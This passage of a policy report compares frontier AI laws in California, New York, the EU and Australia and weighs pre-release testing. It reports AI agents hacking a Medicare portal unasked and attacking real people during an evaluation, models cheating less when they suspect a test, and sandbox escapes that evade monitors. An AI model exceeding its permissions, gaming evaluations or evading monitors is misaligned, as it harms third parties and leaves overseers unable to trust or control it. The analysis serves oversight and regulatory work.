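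Thomas's plan could also hurt defenders. Under it, Hugging Face could lawfully have used a Chinese model during the July break-in only if the agency had already cleared it. Honest companies might struggle with the attestation, since fine-tuning a model for an ordinary business task can accidentally weaken its safeguards. Thomas's wording seems to cover only deliberate changes, which is fairer to these companies, but a regulator would find it harder to prove that a change was deliberate.

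Thomas describes these as near-term measures. He shares Google's long-term goal of a reciprocal system in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. For that system to cover the leading open-weight developers, the Chinese government would have to test Chinese models for dangers to people abroad, and the US government would have to trust the results.

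## What companies would have to publish and report

Legislators have found disclosure the easiest part of a baseline to pass. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that centre on safety frameworks and incident reports, and CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The European Union imposes comparable duties. Australia announced its own plan in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal.

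California's law requires companies to describe their safety practices, which officials can then check. This follows the principle of "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to rules that might not work.

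So far, disclosure rules rely more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### The rules side by side

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

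| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Amended in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Underlying duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Legislation expected in 2027 |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, much like California's | Full text to the EU's AI Office; public summary where needed | Public |
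| Report on each model | Public, by the time of release | Public, much like California's | Full report to the AI Office, normally before release; public summary where needed | None announced |
| Incident report | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | To the government, "rapidly" |
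| Protection for employees | For staff who handle the gravest risks | None in the Act | General EU whistleblower law, plus promises in the Code | None announced |

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

Australia's plan is the least finished of the four. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that companies would have to publish a framework, report incidents quickly, let outsiders evaluate their models, keep security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, and follow the standards as they change. The government has not yet defined an incident or said how many hours a company would have to report one.

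### The safety framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to publish on its website a framework covering ten subjects. These include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

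The company must describe its approach to each subject, but it can choose the approach. It could set its thresholds so high that no model is likely to reach them, or write that it consults outside assessors when it sees fit. Unlike the old voluntary frameworks, the law requires the company to comply with the text it publishes.

The company must review the framework every year and can rewrite it at any time. If a change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't require anyone to approve the justification.

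A company can also keep its better-known promises out of the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic did this in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it dropped the policy's general promise to pause. SB 53 was in force by then, but a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is much harder to enforce under that law.

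The EU Code has stricter requirements for what a framework must contain. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also define measurable tiers of risk in advance and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the full framework, so European officials can read more than Californian officials can. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risks, which usually leaves Europeans with less to read than Californians.

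### The report with each model

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

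The company can publish the report when it releases the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. It doesn't have to publish its assessments or explain why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. A substantially modified model needs a new report, but the company's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial. The argument over whether GPT-4.1 needed a system card could easily happen again as an argument over whether a modification is substantial.

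SB 53 requires no public report on a model used only inside the company. A large developer must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the late changes.

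The EU Code requires signatories to explain their reasoning, which SB 53 does not. A signatory's report to the AI Office must justify the decision to go ahead, state the safety margins and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are especially useful to a regulator. If a company writes that its model is safe because it cannot complete a certain step in making a weapon, officials know to check whether the next version can.

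### Which incidents count

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test meant to bring out such deception does not count.

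A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Three of the four parts therefore apply only after serious harm has occurred. If thieves copied the weights of the best model in the world, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under the first part until somebody was hurt.

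In California, a developer has 15 days from discovery to report an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours for any critical safety incident. Its reporting form requires the same four pieces of information as California's, including whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

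The EU Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report can therefore be short and partly wrong, which is sensible when the company is still working out what its model did.

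### The break-in at Medicare's statistics portal

An incident in Australia shows how much these definitions matter. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

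OpenAI's security staff had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived, and he told the public on 24 September (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)).

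The damage was small. Albanese later said the agent had obtained no personal details, and the government has since published the data the agent did take. But the agent had broken into another country's government computers without anyone asking it to, and a regulator would want to know about an event like that.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would OpenAI have to report it? | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Perhaps | Probably |
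| Who would receive a report? | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office | The Australian government |
| Deadline if the rule applied, counting from 12 August | 27 August | 15 August | 17 August | Not yet set |
| What would the public learn? | Anonymized yearly totals | What the state office puts in its annual report | Nothing by right | Not yet decided |

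The intrusion meets no part of SB 53's definition. Nobody was hurt, the losses were far below $1 billion, and no one has said that the agent deceived OpenAI when it got around a website's defences. New York's definition is nearly the same. California reached a similar conclusion about the larger attack on Hugging Face, which fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. If an agent had disabled a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, OpenAI would have had to report it as a loss of control.

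Earlier bills, the vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, defined incidents more broadly. Both covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, even if that harm had not occurred. One of their examples was a model that acted on its own in a way no user had requested, so the Medicare break-in might have qualified. The narrower definition spares companies from reporting every odd thing an agent does, but it leaves out most of the near misses that a regulator could learn from.

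The EU would require a report only if the breach was "serious", which is doubtful for one involving a few program files and some aggregated statistics. The AI Act's duties also attach to models on the European market, so a developer might argue that they don't cover an experimental agent it never offered there. The attack on Hugging Face would more easily count as serious, because it lasted several days and involved many agents.

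Australia's rule will probably cover events like this because the government is writing it in response to one. The review that followed the break-in recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behavior or cyber incidents" (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). The government has accepted the recommendation, which commits it only to considering such reporting.

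Even under a broad definition, the American and European deadlines start only when a company knows about an incident, so they would not have shortened the 54 days between the break-in and the date by which OpenAI had recorded it. A company that seldom checks its agents' logs will also have less to report. Rules therefore need to require monitoring as well as reporting.

SB 53 also doesn't require the developer, or the California office that receives its reports, to warn the organization whose computers the model entered. The office may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. In the Medicare case, OpenAI warned Services Australia 29 days after recording the intrusion and sent the warning to a general inbox. A rule requiring direct notice to a named security contact would have helped Services Australia more than any of the reports in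 the table.

The public would have learned very little from the formal reports, because California exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027, the state's emergency office will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Australians heard about the portal because their prime minister decided to tell them.

### Employees who report dangers

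Staff can see many of the problems that a definition misses. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the disclosure law.

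The company may not retaliate against an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This high standard is useful because employers can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. They must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom the report accuses. *The New York Times* described a case in which OpenAI executives dismissed staff warnings about testing. In a case like that, the channel could give directors a second source of information about the risks.

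It is less clear whether those employees could have gone to the attorney general. A badly secured test environment might not look like a danger to 50 lives. But if the company had promised secure testing in its framework, the employees could have reported a breach of the framework instead. A detailed framework therefore gives outsiders more to check and also gives employees more to report.

The law doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill late in the process, although contractors do some of the industry's safety testing. The law also doesn't cover engineers with no responsibility for risk, who must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. None of these provisions covers an employee who goes to a newspaper.

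New York's final act has no whistleblower section, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. But the state's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law is in some respects wider than California's special rule, though it doesn't require an AI company to set up an anonymous channel.

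European protection is wider still. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. Under certain conditions, people can go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and no proper action was taken. Under the Code, signatories should also tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year. None of Australia's six duties mentions employees.

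### What companies may hold back

Publishing full details of dangerous test results and security measures could help attackers. Companies also have a commercial interest in hiding how they train and test their models, which is harder to weigh because it can apply to almost any information.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But no official routinely receives the full text. Before seeking it, the attorney general would need a reason to suspect that the developer had used a redaction to hide something.

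The EU handles this better by requiring a full version for officials and a summary for the public. An official who had read the confidential version could tell which of the zeros Wang and colleagues gave for protecting model weights reflected poor security. But spies would have reason to target the AI Office and, to a lesser extent, California's emergency office, where the law lets only staff with a specific need to know see internal-use reports.

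Companies can usually publish a result without the method behind it. A system card could report that a model outperformed most specialists at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and name the outside group that checked the finding, without printing the procedures. If a company also redacts the result, readers have good reason to ask why.

### Whether disclosure changes conduct

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what a company discloses about how it built a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition, in 2023, to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

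The rise in scores in 2024 shows that outside pressure can get companies to publish more. For that year's edition, the researchers asked developers to submit their own reports, and each developer disclosed new information on almost 17 indicators on average. The later fall is harder to interpret, because the 2025 edition changed many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. At the least, the gains of 2024 were not secure. The large American developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

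The index is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Companies earn points for describing their training data or energy use, which SB 53 doesn't require, and IBM's excellent score doesn't mean its models are safer than Anthropic's. The 2025 edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it is more useful as a baseline for judging the law later.

Studies have found that AI documentation often omits safety information. Of the 30 prominent agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, only four had their own system cards, and 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. In a 2024 study of some 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Many of those cards came from small teams and hobbyists, so the agent index is better evidence of what large companies disclose.

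All of this measures only publication. No good study has yet examined whether requiring frontier AI companies to publish their tests leads them to run better ones. Restaurant hygiene grades offer a cautionary comparison, even though they are far easier to act on than a 200-page system card. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display grades in 1998. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores had risen and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reexamined the data and concluded that an earlier salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison, and that there was little evidence the grades had reduced illness.

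Disclosure can still help people other than customers. Rival developers, insurers, legislators and job applicants can use a system card, and so can a regulator deciding which test to make compulsory. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make this modest case for SB 53, which they call a first step. It seems right to measure the law mainly by whether it gives those readers evidence they didn't have before.

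### Weak promises, faithfully kept

A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it. Suppose Company A promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for biological risk for four weeks, and Company B promises "appropriate" testing. Each then tests a model for two weeks. Company A has broken the law, and Company B probably hasn't, although both did the same testing. Company A therefore has a reason to adopt Company B's wording the next year.

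Defenders of the law reply that it makes companies' promises enforceable, unlike voluntary frameworks. An early test came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. Two years earlier, the same accusation would have meant only bad publicity, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported it as a possible violation of SB 53.

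The episode supports the reply only for promises to publish a document, because anyone can notice when one is missing. Outsiders would have far more trouble finding out that a company had cut corners in the tests behind an assessment it published on time. The attorney general can demand internal records, as he did when he subpoenaed OpenAI over its models' behaviour (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026)), but that subpoena came after the incidents had become public.

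Publication puts some pressure on Company B, since customers and journalists can compare its wording with Company A's, but this probably doesn't outweigh the legal advantage of vagueness. The more reliable remedy is to require every framework to state its thresholds in measurable terms, say how long testing lasts and name the person who decides. The EU Code already requires some of this. New York's Department of Financial Services could try to do the same through its rulemaking power. California's emergency office has no comparable power over the contents of a framework, so a company there can keep promising "appropriate" testing unless the legislature intervenes.

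## Whether a baseline must include testing before release

Legislators could require particular tests instead of letting companies promise only "appropriate" testing. They would then have to decide when developers must run the tests and whether a bad result should prevent a release. Both decisions depend on how much a test can reveal about a model.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

In the biological example, volunteers without laboratory training produced better plans for a weapon with help from a new model. An evaluation like that starts with a specific harm, such as a novice trying to grow a particular pathogen, because evaluators can't design tasks to test something as vague as "misuse of biology."

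Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use safe substitutes, such as growing a harmless organism or working out why an experiment failed. A good substitute is difficult for the same reasons as the real task. A model may answer written questions about laboratory procedure perfectly and still be little help to someone trying to find out why their cultures keep dying.

The evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model that refuses every dangerous question scores zero regardless of what it knows, so they often test a version without the usual safeguards. They also give it tools, vary the instructions and allow repeated attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that raising the cap on computation changed both agents' measured capability and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier.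 A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the test allowed too little computation. High scores can also mislead, because AISI found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

The evaluators compare the result with a threshold, which the developer should have set before seeing any scores. Suppose 20 volunteers work with the model and 20 without it, and eight in the first group succeed but only four in the second. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +48 percentage points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the effect might still be huge, so an executive who wants to release the model and a worried colleague can both truthfully cite the trial in support of their positions. To avoid this dispute, the developer should define the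 threshold so that it's clear whether it must act when it can't rule out that the model gives serious help, or only when someone has proved that it does.

The last step is to decide whether to release the model and, if so, under what conditions. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), by Duan, Kara and colleagues, describes evaluations before deployment as a way to set those conditions and design the safeguards. The developer in the biological example could restrict access to vetted laboratories, strengthen its filters and test again.

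### What a clean result can prove

Once the developer has stronger filters, testers attack them. Suppose they make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help and every attempt fails. If the filters let through a fraction p of such attempts, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the filters let through less than about 1% of such attempts. A rate of 1% would mean that 10,000 in a million get through. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 attempts are too few to show it.

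The rule of three, an approximation, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure. Showing that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts would take about three million such trials. Testers might run that many with short automated questions, but not with volunteers in a laboratory or agents that work for days.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real attacks. Three hundred variations on one trick are closer to a single trial than to three hundred independent ones. Real attackers copy whatever works, so the failure rate can jump when someone publishes a new method. AISI has built an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

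A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for rude answers but not for help starting a pandemic. For the gravest harms, a developer has a stronger case if it can show that the model is unable to help cause them, though this gets harder to show as models become more capable.

### Models that suspect a test

Testing before release assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) gives reason to doubt this. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

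A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and carry on as before, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of runs. But the finding makes a pass mark much harder to interpret. Suppose a model passes if testers can show, with 95% confidence, that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs. A model that completes 1,000 runs without misbehaving passes easily, because the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only 40 show how it acts when it suspects nothing. Forty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, far above the 1% limit.

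Early evidence suggests that models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used one artificial task, so peralice calls the results very tentative.

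Developers have better means of measuring how awareness of a test affects a model. In Anthropic's own audits, investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity and judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the models' behaviour. A regulator would need that estimate to set a pass mark.

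*Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that when the evaluation company Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, it saw so much awareness of testing that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo Research (2026) now wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings, so that they can suppress the signals associated with suspecting a test and see whether the model behaves worse.

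More realistic tests would also help, but they are hard to build. When AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was, the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found in simulated replays that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to think the setting is simulated. A failed alignment test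 is thus stronger evidence than a passed one, which is a problem for any rule that permits release when a model passes.

### From disclosure to a power to block

Testing duties differ in who runs the test and what happens after a bad result. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Duty | Who tests | Can the developer release after a bad result? | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
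| Disclose whatever testing took place | The developer, as it sees fit | Yes | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| Compulsory self-testing | The developer | Usually | EU Code, which names four risks to assess |
| Voluntary outside access | A government body or other evaluator, by agreement | Yes | CAISI agreements; June 2026 executive order; first stage of Hassabis's plan |
| Compulsory self-certification | The developer, with later audits | Yes, if it can certify that it followed the rules | Google's FARO |
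| Compulsory outside test with a pass mark | A standards body | No | Second stage of Hassabis's plan |
| Government power to block | A federal agency | Not if the agency objects | Anthropic's proposal |

Lawmakers could easily improve a disclosure rule by making developers list the standard tests they did not run. Compulsory self-testing goes further, but it relies on a company that benefits from a low score to draw out the model's full capabilities. An outside evaluator could check the company's work by repeating a sample of the tests with more computation.

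The federal government has gone no further than voluntary outside access. It has CAISI's agreements with developers and an executive order, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, that concentrates on hacking. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide what score would make a model a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary process for developers to find out whether a model qualified. A model that was poor at hacking but useful to a bioweapons maker would presumably not be covered.

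Under the order, the government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, who get it early so that they can secure critical infrastructure. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The White House withdrew that draft after David Sacks urged the president to reconsider, according to press reports cited in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

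The signed order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray nonetheless sees a substantial oversight system in the order, including the NSA's classified benchmarks and the review window. A later Congress could make that system compulsory without creating a new agency. Because the benchmarks are classified, developers can't train their models to pass them, but outsiders also can't judge their quality.

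Hassabis's plan appears twice in the table because it would start out voluntary and could later become compulsory. Kahn reports that developers would submit models at least 30 days before release. Thirty days is enough for many automated hacking tests but tight for a laboratory trial with volunteers, so developers would need to start the slower tests earlier.

### Where the five companies stand

Meta wants the least required before release and rejects review at that stage. OpenAI supports voluntary access for outside testers, or something stricter if it would let CAISI halt a release.

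As a company, Google favors self-certification, a weaker standard than the head of its AI lab wants in the long run. Anthropic's proposal is the strongest in the table.

Microsoft may have the strictest stated position of the five. Its 2023 blueprint called for a regulator that would license both the deployment of models and the data centres that train them, as Pielemeier and colleagues set out. Licensing keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas a power to block lets the developer release it unless the regulator intervenes. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff, because a failure to act delays release only under licensing. But the blueprint is three years old, and Microsoft's chief executive has since endorsed Hassabis's less strict plan.

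### The bills in the Senate

Members of Congress have proposed the stronger duties but have not passed any. In mid-September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

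On the day the White House accord was signed, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill for mandatory reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz objected. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill's merits, and Warner promised to keep pushing it. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

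Cruz's objection to Warner's bill did not affect the FRONTIER Act, a separate OpenAI-backed House bill on embedded evaluators. Those evaluators could see models long before release, but access alone would not let them block it.

### The case for testing first

If evaluators discover a month after release that an open-weight model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, nobody can withdraw the copies. Fine-tuning may also undo safeguards built into the weights. AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data, and found that the removal was effective but did not necessarily remain so after fine-tuning.

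Outside testers have sometimes assessed such models only after release. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was already public, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. That was reassuring, but if Kimi K3 had been ahead, they could have done little except warn people.

A hosted model can also cause harm before its developer reacts. OpenAI could have switched off the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, but its staff did not record the intrusion for almost eight weeks. Testing before release gives the developer a chance to fix a problem while few people are exposed to it.

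Tests find problems that developers can fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through its evaluations before deployment. But the institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this as one of ten gaps in Britain's approach. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

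Goodwill also tends to shrink as competition grows. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release. A legal minimum testing period would protect testers from hurried developers and keep those developers from losing ground to rivals that skipped the tests.

### The case against

The best reason for caution is that the tests are immature. In a hypothetical group of 500 models, 10 are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would miss 2 dangerous models and flag 49 safe ones.

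| | Test flags it | Test passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Safe** | 49 | 441 | 490 |
| **Total** | 57 | 443 | 500 |

Only 8 of the 57 flagged models, or 14%, are dangerous, so a rule that blocked every flagged model would mostly block safe ones. The test still cuts the share of dangerous models among those released from 2% to less than 0.5%. But two dangerous models are released with an official pass, which may lead customers to take fewer precautions with them. These results are a reason to examine flagged models more closely and block release only if that examination confirms the danger.

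Delay also holds back useful products, including tools that defenders need against hackers. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. On that measure, a 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the closed models' lead.

That is a significant drawback, but a smaller one than Zuckerberg's warning implies. If every American model came out a month later, the lead in released models would shrink by one month in total, not by another month with each model. If the rule didn't cover internal use, developers could keep using a model for their own research during the review. Research would continue at nearly full speed, but the rule would do nothing about dangers inside the company.

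The tester can also cause delays. After the attack by Mythos 5, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most evaluation work around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If British law had required new frontier models to pass those tests at AISI before release, the pause would have delayed all of them. A compulsory system therefore needs more than one qualified tester, or a rule for what happens when testing stops.

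Approval can also become political, since an administration could be slow to clear the models of a company it disliked. Yet the Fable 5 shutdown came in the same month as an order that ruled out mandatory preclearance, so politics can affect releases even without a licensing system. A published standard would leave officials less room for favouritism, but it would be hard to write one for a test that experts still dispute. The immaturity of the tests is therefore the more serious objection.

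### Staged release, monitoring and liability

Releasing a model in stages, first to a few hundred vetted organizations and then to everyone, can give a developer some of the information that testing would. Real use supplies far more trials than a laboratory can. Ten thousand relevant uses without a failure would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.03%, if someone was checking for failures. But vetted customers are unlikely to attempt the worst misuse, so their use reveals more about accidents than about attacks. Staged release also works only while the developer controls access, so it isn't an option for models with open weights.

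Monitoring after release can catch what earlier tests missed. Companies commonly use a second AI model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI has concluded that monitoring should cover an agent's whole task, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to an attack.

This kind of monitoring is getting harder. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

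Monitors that read a model's reasoning face a different difficulty, because models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A model with this ability has less need to write down a plan to misbehave. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. But monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when both are becoming less reliable for related reasons.

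Under liability, a developer chooses its own tests and pays if they prove inadequate. For catastrophic risks, that leaves the developer to judge whether its tests are adequate until after the harm is done.

### Models at work before release

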